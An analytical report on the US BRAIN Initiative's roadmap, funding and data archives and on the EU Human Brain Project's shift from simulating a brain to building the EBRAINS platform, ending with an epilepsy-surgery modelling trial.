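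NIH dated the roadmap August 2025 and released it in November, just as the discovery phase was due to end. NIH's staff wrote in the full version that a "technology-driven and disease-agnostic approach" had been the "cornerstone" of the initiative's success, and that they would continue with it. This suggests that the programme probably had not moved on to discovery in 2021.

They also promised five deliverables within ten years, most of them platforms, devices or routes to treatment. The fourth is "fundamental principles of brain function", which echoes priority 5 of the 2014 plan. NIH didn't name any principle it expected to find or say how it would count the ones it found, but listing this deliverable beside a data platform makes it look like something a team can finish.

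The plainest official assessment is in NIH's *BRAIN Initiative*, an August 2026 call for applications from teams seeking to explain how circuits and their cells produce behaviour. NIH staff wrote that molecular and cellular research now offers detailed parts lists, but that the role of so many kinds of cell in the brain's computations "is not well understood" and linking the cells to circuit function and behaviour "remains a major hurdle". Ten weeks later, Strick praised the basal ganglia atlas. Both assessments can be right, because a good parts list is useful well before researchers know what most of the parts do.

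In this call, unlike the 2014 panel, NIH defined a mechanistic insight. It is an explanation of how specified parts of a circuit cause a function through their activity and interactions, in a form that yields testable predictions. Every team must study the components of a circuit, its activity and a behaviour together, in at least one species. NIH will reject any application that mainly collects large datasets without a clear plan for using them to find a mechanism. A reviewer could apply this standard to a single project, but still could not use it to judge when the brain as a whole had been explained.

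NIH intends to spend up to $8 million a year on the programme, about 2 percent of its 2026 BRAIN budget, through at most five awards. Other BRAIN grants also support research on how circuits work, so the true share for discovery is higher, but this programme is the most direct attempt to use the tools for their intended purpose. By comparison, the network making cell atlases received $500 million.

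Some of that difference is reasonable. Sequencing millions of cells costs more than developing theories about them, and explaining a circuit may need only a few good laboratories. The tools also arrived late relative to the plan. The mouse census appeared at the end of 2023 and the cortical map in 2025, so researchers have had between one and three years to use them. On balance, there have been discoveries, mostly from particular laboratories and collaborations, while the programme as a whole continued to build tools.

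### Twelve petabytes in nine places

The tools have produced data faster than anyone can combine them. BRAIN's archives hold nearly 12 petabytes (12 million gigabytes) in nine repositories, and some datasets exceed 300 terabytes. To find out whether cells with a certain pattern of genes also have a certain pattern of connections, a researcher may need to search several platforms with different formats and rules. NIH staff acknowledged in the roadmap that important relationships stay "undiscoverable" while the data are scattered, and that researchers spend more time wrangling data than making advances.

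The programmes' separate archives are a problem for priority 7, which depended on combining their work. Each programme had good reason to build an archive that suited its own kind of data, because brain scans and gene sequences have little in common as files. Many laboratories now store recordings of neurons in one common format and brain scans in another, which makes each kind of data easier to reuse.

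John Ngai, who directs the initiative at NIH, defends the scale of the data collection. When the basal ganglia atlas came out, he argued that such fine detail creates many opportunities to understand both basic brain function and the cellular causes of disease, and that the work was already paving the way to targeted therapies for Huntington's and Parkinson's (Newsroom America, *NIH-Funded Scientists Map the Brain's Basal Ganglia in Unprecedented Detail*, 2026). The claim about opportunities is sound, and the six zones of the striatum are an example. The claim about therapies is still a hope, because knowing which cells change in a disease can suggest where to aim a drug, but the drug still has to be developed.

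The BRAIN Initiative began by promising tools and now has infrastructure to maintain, including its data archives. Ngai expects the archives to grow about a thousandfold, from petabytes to exabytes, and sees making the data compatible as a separate problem. NIH plans to connect the archives but keep them separate. It wants common descriptions of the data and a single login in the first two years, searches across different kinds of data by year 5, and AI-powered search after that. Its staff recognise that the system will succeed only if researchers use and trust it. They also warn that archives funded by ordinary grants face an uncertain future each time a grant ends.

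### What the critics said about the next ten years

Outside scientists wrote most of the 2014 plan and the 2019 review. For the roadmap, Ngai instead asked about 100 people who worked for the initiative to "dream big", then showed their combined answers to outside researchers. The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers ‘dream big’ amid shifts in leadership, funding* includes reactions from four neuroscientists.

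J. Anthony Movshon of New York University considered the roadmap scientifically reasonable and a thoughtful attempt to protect an important initiative, but he complained that it was vague about how NIH would reach its goals: "It doesn't give you something to argue with." The 2014 plan was specific enough that a critic could say 100 microns was the wrong spacing, or a million neurons too many or too few, whereas it is difficult to dispute a promise of a "user-friendly" knowledge ecosystem. Movshon also doubted that NIH could add much in NeuroAI, the roadmap's name for work between neuroscience and artificial intelligence, because industry already invests so heavily there.

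Moriel Zelikowsky of the University of Utah worried that the initiative's shifting priorities left some proposals without a place at NIH, because it had supported risky questions and new tools that fitted nowhere else there. This criticism is a reason to doubt that BRAIN should simply have moved on from technology to discovery or treatment, which other parts of NIH already fund.

Joshua Sanes of Harvard was enthusiastic about the plans for human neuroscience, and described the work on therapies as the clinical follow-up to two decades of mapping circuits. But he guessed that, if politics stayed on its current course, nobody would achieve the goals in the United States within ten years. The administration had just removed Walter Koroshetz, one of the initiative's two co-directors, and the other post had been filled only on an acting basis since June 2024. Eve Marder of Brandeis University,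 who was hearing from colleagues struggling to keep their laboratories open, thought a ten-year plan might be a waste of effort when nobody knew what would happen to funding in the next year.

Ngai replied that the work would continue at any level of funding, and that its breadth would depend on that level. This is true of a collection of grants, which NIH can shrink almost without limit, but less true of an atlas or an archive, because a half-finished one may be worth much less than half as much as a complete one.

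An NIH funding call soon illustrated Marder's concern about short horizons. NIH released the call, for teams to explain circuits, on 31 August 2026 and set the first deadline for 7 October. Applicants had 38 days, and one former recipient told The Transmitter that "a month is crazy" (*Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative*, 2026). NIH requires three to six senior researchers with different expertise to agree on a single aim. It also tells them to consult its staff at least eight weeks before the deadline, which for the October round was nearly three weeks before the call came out. Later rounds in June 2027 and June 2028 leave more time.

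### Where the money went

NIH's BRAIN budget fell by more than half between 2023 and 2025, mostly because of a funding schedule Congress had set in December 2016 rather than a loss of confidence. The 21st Century Cures Act gave the initiative about $1.5 billion over ten years, on top of NIH's ordinary budget, and fixed each year's amount in advance, with steep rises and falls.

| Fiscal year | Ordinary NIH funding ($ million) | Cures Act ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
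|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |
| 2027 | undecided | 0 | undecided |

The $359 million fall in the BRAIN Initiative's funding between 2023 and 2025 matches the fall in its Cures Act money. Congress had set the Cures Act amounts before the cell census published anything, so they cannot be a judgement on its results. The partial recovery in 2026 also came largely from a scheduled rise in the Cures Act payment, according to The Transmitter.

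Congress did make one damaging choice of its own when it cut the initiative's ordinary funding by about half in 2023, from $468 million to $230 million. The Cures Act payment jumped that year, so the total still rose and the cut was easy to overlook. When the payment shrank the next year, Congress kept the ordinary funding at the reduced level. The planners of 2014 had wanted additional money, but the Cures Act payments had replaced part of the ordinary funding and were due to expire.

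A shortage of money also cannot explain why the discovery phase was so modest. The panel had asked for about $500 million a year over 2021–25, and the initiative received slightly more than that on average, including $560 million in 2021. But nearly three-quarters of the money arrived in the first three years, and laboratories then had to plan their research around a sudden drop.

It is harder to tell whether the tools protected the budget, because nobody knows what Congress would have done without them. The 2026 law is limited evidence. In it, Congress raised the initiative's ordinary funding by $4 million, or 1.7 percent, and NIH's base budget by $415 million, or about 0.9 percent, to $47.2 billion, according to SfN. Legislators treated BRAIN a little better than the rest of NIH and gave no sign that they thought it had failed. But they did not restore the funding it had lost, despite a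 finished mouse census and a celebrated map of the cortex.

The initiative's supporters cite treatments as well as tools. Treatments are easier to defend in public than a list of 5,322 clusters. In *From Discovery to Hope* (2026), Caroline Montojo, president of the Dana Foundation and a long-standing partner of the initiative, argued for federal funding partly by pointing to patients. One example was a small pilot study of people with severe post-traumatic stress disorder, in which implanted devices detected activity linked to fear and responded with stimulation.

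With the Cures Act payments about to end, 150 organisations asked Congress in the spring for $468 million for the initiative in 2027, matching its ordinary funding in 2022, according to The Transmitter. The House bill has no Cures Act money to replace the lost $195 million, as House Appropriations Committee Democrats pointed out. The Senate committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* directs agencies to give most applicants at least 60 days where practicable, which would rule out most deadlines like the one in October. Negotiators had not settled the final figures in early December, and the temporary law funding the agencies expires on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. If Congress repeats the ordinary funding of 2026, the initiative will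 have $234 million, about a third of what it had in 2023.

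## How did the Human Brain Project go from simulating a brain to building a platform?

The Human Brain Project planned from the start to build computing platforms as well as the simulated human brain that made it famous. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists protested against the project. Over the next few years its leaders gave up on simulating the whole human brain cell by cell and made the platforms their main product. They described this as confirming the original aim. Platforms had been part of that aim, but their purpose changed. They were first meant mostly to feed and run simulations, but later became services for neuroscientists with questions of their own.

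### A simulated brain within ten years

In a 2009 TED talk, four years before the Human Brain Project began, Henry Markram promised a computer model of the human brain. "We can do it within 10 years", he said, and he offered to send a hologram to address the audience if it worked, according to Orbiter's *Unfulfilled Promises*. He was then running the Blue Brain Project, which he had launched with IBM at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL) to simulate about 100,000 neurons of a rat's cortex.

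The European Commission invited proposals for its Flagships in July 2010 and chose Markram's in January 2013. The proposal's purpose, as quoted in the World Economic Forum's *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project* (2015), was to "understand the human brain by simulation". Researchers would work from the bottom up, building a model with as much detail as they could about cells and their connections, then running it on a supercomputer to see what behaviour emerged.

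Many scientists who joined did not believe in the timetable. The neuroscientists Frégnac and Laurent (2014), in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, recalled that they and others joined despite their doubts because such an opportunity seemed unlikely to come again. The Commission's selection criteria included the size of the scientific community involved, so every sceptic who joined made the proposal stronger. Frégnac (2023), in *Flagship Afterthoughts*, wrote that most participants had thought from the start that a full digital human brain was unlikely within ten years. Flagships were supposed to be bold, and he suspected that few people thought the project had to deliver what the proposal promised. The theorists of the German Bernstein centres and the Gatsby unit in London did withdraw, after a conflict with Markram over the roadmap in 2011.

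The cell-level simulation was also a fairly small part of the work. Destexhe (2021), a founding member, estimated in *In Silico, Computer Simulations from Neurons up to the Whole Brain* that it took perhaps 10 percent of the budget and effort. The largest share went to technology, including databases, atlases, robotics and neuromorphic computers, whose circuits imitate the way neurons signal. Much of this technology came from a second group of European laboratories, including Destexhe's. They had spent years turning principles from brain experiments into hardware before merging their plans with Markram's.

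The plan shifted further towards technology before the project started. According to Frégnac, the contract that Markram and EPFL negotiated with the Commission was quite different from the winning proposal. It emphasized databases and supercomputing more, and put information technology ahead of basic brain science. He thought the negotiators had most likely made these changes to suit the part of the Commission responsible for information technology, which was funding the project.

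### Cognitive neuroscience loses its place

Markram, Karlheinz Meier and Richard Frackowiak ran the project as its three directors. In March 2014 the wider board met in Paris, with Destexhe as host, and voted on whether to remove cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces perception, memory and thought, from the core of the project. Stanislas Dehaene led the project's cognitive neuroscientists, and most of its other neuroscientists supported them, but the three directors forced the removal through against nearly half of the project. Destexhe wrote that the directors' reasons were still obscure seven years later.

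All 18 of the subproject's principal investigators, including its director, resigned. The plans for the second phase also ended research on monkeys and limited experiments mainly to human brain imaging and atlases. These atlases record where cells, genes and connections are, usually without experiments on what they do.

The project's planning documents offer a possible explanation. *Brain in the Shell*, a study of these documents by the philosophers Haueis and Slaby, found that the planners believed earlier research had already produced most of the data needed to understand the brain. On that view, the project needed ways to combine the data, and new experiments could wait. But somebody still had to decide what a simulated brain should be able to do and check whether it could, and the people best qualified to do so had just resigned.

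In the open letter of July 2014, neuroscientists objected to the project's narrow approach and to the way its leaders ran it. Frégnac and Laurent, one of whom had signed, explained the scientific complaint in *Nature* that September. They wrote that the public assumed the project would produce knowledge about how the brain works, but it was turning into "an expensive database-management project with a hunt for new computing architectures". They complained that a huge database would feed simulations that tested no particular hypothesis, while the experiments that might have corrected the simulations were disappearing. They did not object to databases as such.

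Frackowiak had defended the project as a CERN for the brain, comparing it to the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. Frégnac and Laurent replied that physicists built CERN around large shared instruments to collect data and test carefully constructed hypotheses, and that the Human Brain Project had neither the instruments nor the hypotheses. Their objection is fair, and it applies to any research infrastructure whose builders expect to find the questions later.

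The signatories had power because of how the project was funded. The Commission would provide about €430 million for the core team, but most of the rest of the billion euros depended on scientists across Europe winning grants elsewhere and bringing their work into the project. Frégnac and Laurent warned that the planned databases might stay empty if the signatories kept their pledge not to take part.

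They saw three options for the project. It could drop neuroscience, become a pure technology programme and change its name. It could split in two, with a separate body to fund brain research. Or it could restore experimental neuroscience and reform its management, which they considered the hardest. The first would have been the most honest reframing, because nobody would have kept expecting the technology programme to explain the brain.

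### What the reviewers and mediators asked for

The Commission's experts soon sided with the critics on two points. When they evaluated the agreement for the project's second phase, they recommended restoring cognitive neuroscience, which had been in the original proposal, and changing how the project was governed, Swissinfo reported.

Another Commission panel reviewed the project's first year and published its conclusions in March 2015. Accounts of the review differ. The journalist Bob Grant, in *Human Brain Project Reviewed*, summed it up as a demand to reform or die. In slides for its funders that September, the Human Brain Project (2015) called it a positive review of a good project that had fulfilled many of its first-year goals. Both accounts may be accurate, since a panel can approve of a year's work and still find the management unacceptable. The project's executive director, Ebell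 (2016), was franker in *HBP update*, describing the challenges of 2014 and early 2015 as "existential".

In the autumn of 2014, the project's board started a mediation process chaired by Wolfgang Marquardt, director of Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research centre and project partner. The mediation committee had 27 members from inside and outside the project, including Peter Dayan of University College London, a vocal opponent of the simulation. On 26 February 2015, before the mediators had published anything, the board voted to disband the three-member executive committee, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe’s Human Brain Project* (2015).

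The mediators published their 53-page report on 19 March. All but two of them agreed with the critics almost point by point, according to Theil's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* (2015). They called the project visionary but "overly ambitious" about simulating the whole human brain and about the medical benefits. They noted that the simulation still made up much of the project's core. They advised the directors to divide the simulation into smaller, better-defined computing problems, each modelling a specific part of the brain's anatomy or function, according to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015).

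The mediators fully supported the neuroinformatics platforms, which would give researchers computational tools and mathematical models. They wanted the project to develop them together with a set of complementary models at different scales. Theil reported that Dayan and Zachary Mainen, one of the organisers of the open letter, also fully supported the work on tools and on combining data.

The mediators asked the project to bring back cognitive neuroscience and systems neuroscience, the study of how neural circuits work. They also wanted it to reserve part of the budget for open competitions so that outside groups could join. They wanted its governance to be more open and power to be less concentrated. The graphene Flagship, which the Commission had launched at the same time, already had a board that included all its subproject leaders, and it had caused little controversy.

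Pipa and colleagues list two other recommendations that addressed the underlying problem. The project should set concrete long-term objectives that it could achieve in the time available, and it should pursue fewer priorities. The mediators also told the consortium that it had a fundamental responsibility to describe its mission accurately. They had concluded that unrealistic expectations about understanding the brain and treating its diseases had damaged the project's scientific credibility.

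Andreas Herz, a computational neuroscientist in Munich and one of the mediators, thought the deeper fault was in how the EU makes decisions. Theil agreed, and contrasted the Commission's confidential reviews with the public workshops in which American neuroscientists had shaped the BRAIN Initiative. The mediators could reorganise the project but could not change the selection process that had rewarded its promises.

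### The scientific case against the simulation

Simulation was attractive mainly because researchers could in principle change anything in a simulated brain and repeat the experiment as often as they liked. In a living brain, they can reach only some cells and alter only some processes.

Eve Marder, who advised the BRAIN Initiative, rejected the idea of copying the brain's complexity. She told Nautilus that a good model is a simplified version that reveals general principles. A simulation with everything in it, she said, would be "as complex as the biological system, but wrong". It would be about as hard to understand as the brain itself, and it would be inaccurate because nobody could collect all the data and the modellers would have to estimate or make up many of the details.

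The second half of this argument is stronger. An accurate copy would be useful even if nobody understood it, because researchers could experiment on it faster and more freely than on an animal. But if the modellers have invented many of the details, nobody can tell whether a surprising result comes from the brain's real organisation or from a guess about a connection.

Edvard Moser, who shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in medicine and signed the open letter, said that to simulate even part of a brain, scientists have to start with a hypothesis about how it works. Dayan told Nautilus that everyone considered the simulation "a scientifically misguided endeavor". He can't have meant everyone in the field, or even in the project, since Markram and others still believed in it.

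Destexhe defended the bottom-up approach. He argued that physicists explain solids, liquids and turbulence from the way molecules interact, and that neuroscientists have explained some brain states, illusions and decisions from networks of simplified neurons. He is right that bottom-up models can work, but his neuroscience examples use simplified neurons, so they support Marder's view of what a model is for.

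He also described another way to simulate a whole brain, in which each unit of the model stands for a population of neurons in a tiny region. Researchers fit the model to brain scans or electrical recordings, which also measure populations. Some of these models run on a laptop. The project kept this kind of simulation and abandoned the attempt to simulate a whole brain at cellular resolution, which Markram's Blue Brain Project continued on its own.

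### What changed after 2015

The project adopted most of the management reforms quickly. It opened €8.9 million to general competition and in September 2015 chose four new projects in systems and cognitive neuroscience. Scientific American's *Troubled Billion-Euro Brain Project Secures Another 3 Years' Funding* reports that it then focused on memory, the sleep–wake cycle, visual processing and consciousness, following the mediators' advice to concentrate on a few brain functions. Every group, including Markram's, would have to reapply for money every two years.

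By the next year the project had a board with one representative from each member country, a second board of scientists to plan the work, and a directorate to manage it. In June 2016 Katrin Amunts, a brain anatomist at Jülich who had built maps of the human brain, became chair of the scientific board. The project's leadership was moving away from Lausanne and from the people who had most wanted a cell-level simulation.

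Frégnac, who had taken part in the first phase, was still sceptical in November 2015 and thought it much too early to judge the effect of the mediation. Pipa and colleagues later concluded that the consortium had "responded in full" to the mediators. That seems generous, at least for the early years, because in 2016 the project still had 117 partner institutions and twelve subprojects working on everything from mouse genes to robots, which does not seem like a small number of priorities.

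### Six platforms for other people's research

In the September 2015 slides, the project's managers said their next step was to go "from platforms to a research infrastructure". *The Human Brain Project* (Amunts, Ebell and colleagues, 2016) describes the six platforms in detail.

| Platform | What it was for |
|---|---|
| Neuroinformatics | Searching brain data and atlases, with a record of where each dataset came from |
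| Brain Simulation | Building and running models of brain circuits at different levels of detail |
| High-Performance Analytics and Computing | Supercomputers and storage for large models and datasets |
| Medical Informatics | Analysing anonymised patient data that stays in the hospitals |
| Neuromorphic Computing | Running simplified brain models on hardware that works like neurons |
| Neurorobotics | Connecting brain models to real or simulated robots |

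Researchers reached all six platforms through a website, the Collaboratory, where they could also share data and software before publishing. By September 2015 more than 600 people had signed up, all from inside the project. The managers opened the platforms to everyone else in March 2016, and about 700 outsiders had joined by that autumn. Those sign-ups were the first evidence of outside interest, though they are a much weaker sign of adoption than regular use in research.

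The project's slides said that the requirements of research must drive an infrastructure, "or else there will be no users". So the project set up six co-design projects, in which neuroscientists and engineers developed parts of the infrastructure together. Researchers used a shared database to describe the science they wanted to do, the software and data it would require, and when each component was due, so that engineers could build to their requests.

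This was a sensible answer to the complaint that computing had pushed neuroscience out, because it made neuroscientists the users of what the engineers built. But most of those users belonged to the project. Its four neuroscience subprojects were the first to use the platforms, and Amunts and colleagues expected them to pilot the system before the wider community arrived. Researchers paid by a project will put up with an awkward tool for longer than outsiders will, so their use of it can't show whether outsiders would use it.

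### Money for a project, but not for a facility

The Commission paid for the project in stages. The first phase cost €54 million. In 2015, the managers planned for four more grants, of €89 million, €88 million, €150 million and €100 million, with the last ending in 2025. Before each new grant, reviewers would have to approve a formal proposal, and the project could add partners or drop those that had not contributed as expected.

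The Human Brain Project never received the last of its planned grants. The €150 million for the phase that began in 2020 was its final EU grant, according to Science|Business' *Rethink for Human Brain Project as it enters the final phase* (2020). Its leaders therefore had three years to turn a collection of platforms into something that could continue after the project ended.

Amunts and colleagues admitted in 2016 that the core project was "not conceived or funded to deliver a large-scale operational-grade research facility". They hoped member countries would contribute the missing pieces, and planned a new legal body, modelled on an international organisation, to assemble them. Research Professional News reported that the mediators had warned the year before that national agencies were reluctant to become partners, EU funding was shrinking and the project's scientific goals were widening.

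In the final phase the six platforms became EBRAINS. Engineers linked them so that a researcher could do several steps of a study in one system, such as taking data from an atlas, using them in a model and running the model on a supercomputer. Three of the project's six work packages built the infrastructure and the other three did science, which now focused on brain networks, consciousness and artificial networks based on the brain. A new non-profit organisation, also called EBRAINS, was to take over coordinating the whole project from EPFL.

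By then, the first objective on the project's official list, in CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, was to establish EBRAINS and so increase the use of shared data, models and virtual experiments. The second was an atlas of the human brain. The list included a promise of more capacity to model the brain's networks, but no commitment to simulate a complete brain.

### Was infrastructure always the aim?

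Amunts and colleagues wrote that the project's objectives "were adjusted" after the first external review to stress infrastructure more explicitly. In the next sentence, they wrote that the primary objective "has been confirmed" as building a European infrastructure for brain science. The word "confirmed" suggests that the objective had not changed, although they had just described an adjustment.

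There is good evidence that the project planned to build a platform from the start. Pipa and colleagues quote the original grant proposal, whose aim was "to build an integrated ICT infrastructure" (information and communication technology) for a worldwide collaboration. The 2013 plans already included the six platforms. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* also lists tools and infrastructure among the key aims at the launch. If Destexhe is roughly right that the cell-level simulation received 10 percent of the funding, critics who treated it as the whole project were ignoring most of what the project paid for.

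In September 2014, six months before the mediators reported, Frégnac and Laurent complained that the project was becoming a database programme. Their complaint also shows that the project's leaders can't have turned to infrastructure because the mediators discredited the simulation, since objections to the amount of infrastructure in the plan had already helped provoke the revolt.

The other reading is that the leaders retreated, or "backpedaled", as Requarth put it, when they recast the simulation as a way to organise data. Dayan's remarks to Nautilus show why a retreat would have been tempting. He thought the simulation was misguided but agreed with Markram that neuroscientists needed a shared database, so infrastructure was the one part of the plan that even a determined opponent would defend.

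The original proposal also said the infrastructure would serve a collaboration whose purpose was "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". When Amunts and colleagues confirmed the primary objective in 2016, they described the infrastructure, originally a means to that end, as the project's reason for existing. They still wanted to understand the brain at every level and expected to tackle whole-brain modelling on future supercomputers, but they no longer presented a simulated brain as the result by which to judge the work.

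This also helps to reconcile Destexhe's 10 percent with the mediators' finding that simulation was much of the core. Most of the platforms supported simulation. The databases would supply a brain model with its details, the supercomputers and neuromorphic machines would run it, and the robots would give it a body. A budget could therefore assign only a tenth of the money to cell-level simulation while much of the rest went to work that supported simulation of some kind. Destexhe belonged to the group that built neuromorphic hardware and was understandably tired of reading that the project was all about Markram, but he did not show that the politicians who approved the project saw a separate reason to fund the other 90 percent.

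The leaders retreated gradually. In the slides of September 2015, half a year after the mediators had called the plan overambitious, a "working simulation of the brain" was still first on the list of things the project would develop. The slides gave no level of detail for it, which left room to substitute the simpler kind later. In 2021 Destexhe wrote that the project had abandoned cellular resolution and that whole-brain models had never been a goal in themselves.

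People inside the project also disagreed about what had happened. Pawel Swieboda, its director general in the last phase, told Science|Business in 2020 that it was still focusing on the original vision and had added the relevant disciplines. Rainer Goebel, one of the mediators, who later led a work package, called the reform "a big change in the philosophy", because researchers now also started from what the brain does and worked down to its parts. He said this had brought the project closer to its original goal. That goal was worded so broadly that both men could claim to be faithful to it.

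Frégnac's account of the contract negotiations suggests a third reading, probably the best one, in which the project turned towards infrastructure before it started, mainly to suit a funder whose business was computing. The crisis of 2014 then forced the leaders to decide whom the infrastructure was for. Frégnac was a participant who became a critic, and he was writing more than ten years after the negotiations, so his explanation of the motives is partly a guess. But this reading fits the dates better than either of the simpler ones, and it explains how neuroscientists could protest against an infrastructure project and end up with a better-organised one.

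When it turned to building a platform, the project gave up its goal of simulating every cell in a human brain within ten years. That goal was unusual because it came close to having an endpoint, which understanding the brain does not have. Critics could have counted the simulated cells in 2023, even if they could not have agreed on whether the cells behaved correctly. The project's leaders almost certainly could not have kept such a definite promise, and they replaced it with one they could keep.

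The change from simulation to platform made the project much harder to judge as a whole. Frégnac complained that its managers had revised many objectives and that the Commission had often replaced the expert reviewers between phases, so nobody followed the work from start to finish by a single standard. In 2024 the Commission's panel judged the project as infrastructure and found that it had done well. The panel did not have to address what had happened to the original goal of simulating a brain.

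## What did EBRAINS deliver, and who keeps it running?

EBRAINS gave neuroscientists a detailed atlas of the human brain, a catalogue of shared data and a place to run simulations. Several thousand people had used it by the time the Human Brain Project ended in September 2023, though it is unclear how many were outsiders who came to depend on it. Since then it has relied on EU grants and contributions from its members. In late 2026 its managers were still setting up the legal body they hope will bring steadier funding.

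### Who judged the project

Pipa and four colleagues finished the Commission's ten-year assessment in July 2024. Four of the five work at universities in Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Ireland, and the fifth works at a company in Spain. The Commission called them external and independent, but the department that appointed them had also funded the project.

All five panel members had helped to review the project while it was running. This partly answers Yves Frégnac's complaint that the reviewers kept changing, but it also means the panel was judging the results of advice its own members had helped to give. They drew on the project's reports and brochures, the Commission's earlier reviews, and interviews with people inside the project, such as its scientific director, Katrin Amunts. They listed no interviews with critics and no survey of outside users.

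The panel treated the digital infrastructure as the project's main objective, but also considered the general aims of the EU's Flagships, which include helping European industry. There was little doubt that the project had met its main objective, because EBRAINS was online and working. It was harder to judge how much difference EBRAINS had made to anyone's research, and the panel's evidence on this was mostly counts.

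### What the counts can show

| Figure | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,029 datasets | Researchers have deposited and described a lot of data | How often anyone reuses them |
| 160 interoperable tools | A large collection of software works within one system | Who built the tools, and which ones people use |
| 8,475 returning users (September 2023) | Interest well beyond the project's 500 or so researchers | How many were outsiders, and how often they returned |
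| 1,491 institutions with users | Interest is widely spread | How deep it goes, since the average is under six users each |
| About 70,000 catalogue searches a month (2024) | The catalogue is busy | Whether people or software ran the searches |
| About 1,500 atlas users a month (2024) | Regular traffic to one of the most popular tools | Whether they were doing research, teaching or just looking |
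| 9 of 15 performance indicators above target | The project did better than it had planned on most of its own measures | How demanding the targets were, and whether it met the other six |

The number of users is the most important figure and the least reliable. Pipa and colleagues call the 8,475 people "returning users" in their summary and "users" later on. They warn that the project's figures don't separate out people who logged in only once, and that the exact number of users outside the project is missing. They argue that even a lower number of outsiders would be impressive for such a new platform. That may be true, but logging in doesn't show that someone has adopted the platform, and the project did not publish a count of outsiders who used it regularly.

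The atlas figure of 1,500 people a month is better evidence because it counts different people over a fixed period, and it is respectable for a specialised atlas. The atlas contains more than 200 maps of brain areas, which anatomists drew by examining the cells in thin slices of post-mortem brains. Because they used several people's brains, the maps give the probability that a particular spot belongs to each area. Scientific American reported that the project's scientists used the atlas to identify six previously unknown areas in the prefrontal cortex that contribute to memory, language, attention and music processing.

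The maps can also show differences that coarser labels hide. In one study the panel describes, researchers compared brain scans of 73 people with depression and 73 healthy people. They used the maps to divide the frontal pole, at the front of the brain, into two areas. The area nearer the midline, on the left side, best distinguished the two groups. Labels based only on the brain's visible folds would have combined the two areas.

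The 160 tools include both the Human Brain Project's own inventions and older software that it adopted. Two of the simulation programs that the panel singles out, NEURON and NEST, were in use before the project began, while a third, Arbor, came out of it. The two large neuromorphic computers, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, also came from earlier projects, but the Human Brain Project paid for the software that turned them into services open to outside researchers. The same kind of unglamorous work made GCaMP6 useful to American laboratories, and funders often neglect it.

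EBRAINS also has one catalogue, the Knowledge Graph, for its data, models and software. NIH keeps its BRAIN data in nine repositories and is still planning a comparable search across them. But the EBRAINS collection is much smaller, and the panel found that the project's scientists were still moving their data into it when the project ended.

The Medical Informatics Platform shows that a tool can be widely installed but little used. It was running in 60 hospitals by the end of the project, according to the project's final report on CORDIS, the EU's research database. Less than a year later, Pipa and colleagues wrote that its use "has remained limited". They blamed its very wide aim and the difficulty of sharing medical data under European privacy law. A newer platform, for recordings from electrodes inside the brain, had reached only ten hospitals but seemed to the panel to work better, because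 it served one kind of data and specific projects.

### €607 million or €406 million?

The panel described the whole €607 million as EU funding. This is almost certainly a mistake, because EBRAINS's *Human Brain Project* gives the same total but includes partners' contributions in it.

Adding up the individual grants confirms that the EU's share was €406 million. The EU granted €381 million for the four phases and added €25 million in January 2018 for supercomputing and data storage. About €201 million therefore came from other sources.

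Dividing the full €607 million by 8,475 returning users gives roughly €72,000 per user, or about €48,000 counting only the EU's money. Both figures are crude. The money also paid for most of the project's work beyond the platform, including research behind 3,137 publications, new computer chips and training for 5,500 people. The user count dates from a single month, and a good atlas may serve researchers for decades. Some of those users may have looked around once and left, in which case the cost per regular user would be higher.

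An average cost per user also counts all users equally. It was a lot to spend on someone who opened the atlas once, but many times that amount would have been worth spending on a team that used the project's models to improve brain surgery, as one team has been trying to do since 2019.

### A virtual brain for the surgeon

Some people with epilepsy keep having seizures despite medication. If the seizures start in one part of the brain, a surgeon may be able to remove it, but doctors have to find it first. They often use stereo-EEG, which records seizures through thin electrodes placed deep in the brain. The electrodes reach only a few places. According to EBRAINS's *EPINOV Clinical Trial*, about 40 percent of patients still have seizures after surgery, a share that has barely improved in 50 years.

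Viktor Jirsa and colleagues at Aix-Marseille University developed the Virtual Epileptic Patient to help estimate where seizures start when electrodes cover only part of the brain. The review *Multimodal neuroimaging fusion in presurgical evaluation of drug-resistant epilepsy* explains the method. The researchers use one MRI scan to divide the patient's brain into regions and another to estimate how strongly the regions are connected. They give each region a set of equations that can switch between normal activity and a seizure. Then they use Bayesian inference, a way of estimating unknown quantities from data, to adjust the model until its seizures match those the electrodes recorded. They estimate that the seizures start in the regions that must be most excitable to produce this match. Surgeons can then remove regions from the virtual brain and see whether its seizures stop.

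When the project gave up on simulating every cell, it kept this simpler kind of whole-brain simulation, which is built from populations of neurons.

The team first tried the method on 53 patients whom doctors had already examined. Its precision was 0.6, meaning that the doctors had also identified about 60 percent of the regions it picked. The doctors' judgement is a poor standard when so many operations fail, so the other regions could be the model's mistakes or places the doctors had missed.

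Physics World's *Virtual brain helps improve the outcome of epilepsy surgery* reported that in patients who still had seizures after surgery, an average of 41 percent of the regions the model flagged looked like false alarms, a larger share than in patients whose seizures had stopped. The researchers suggested that many of these were diseased regions that the surgeon had left in place. This is plausible, but a failed operation shows only that the surgeon missed something, not that the model had flagged what was missed.

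The EPINOV trial, which Jirsa and colleagues launched in June 2019, was designed to find out. According to Veeva's *Improving epilepsy surgery management and prognosis using virtual epileptic patient software VEP*, it takes patients aged 12 to 65 whose seizures start in one area of the brain, whose drugs have failed and who need stereo-EEG. The plan was to assign 356 patients at random to two groups, with doctors seeing the model's results when planning surgery for only one of them. The main measure of success, according to trials.co, is whether patients become free of disabling seizures.

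Random assignment makes this a much better test than reviewing old cases. One weakness, which the trial's designers could hardly avoid, is that the doctors know which patients have a model and may plan those operations more carefully. Any improvement would then be partly due to the extra attention. The trial also tests the model and the doctors together, so the model will look useless if surgeons ignore its correct predictions.

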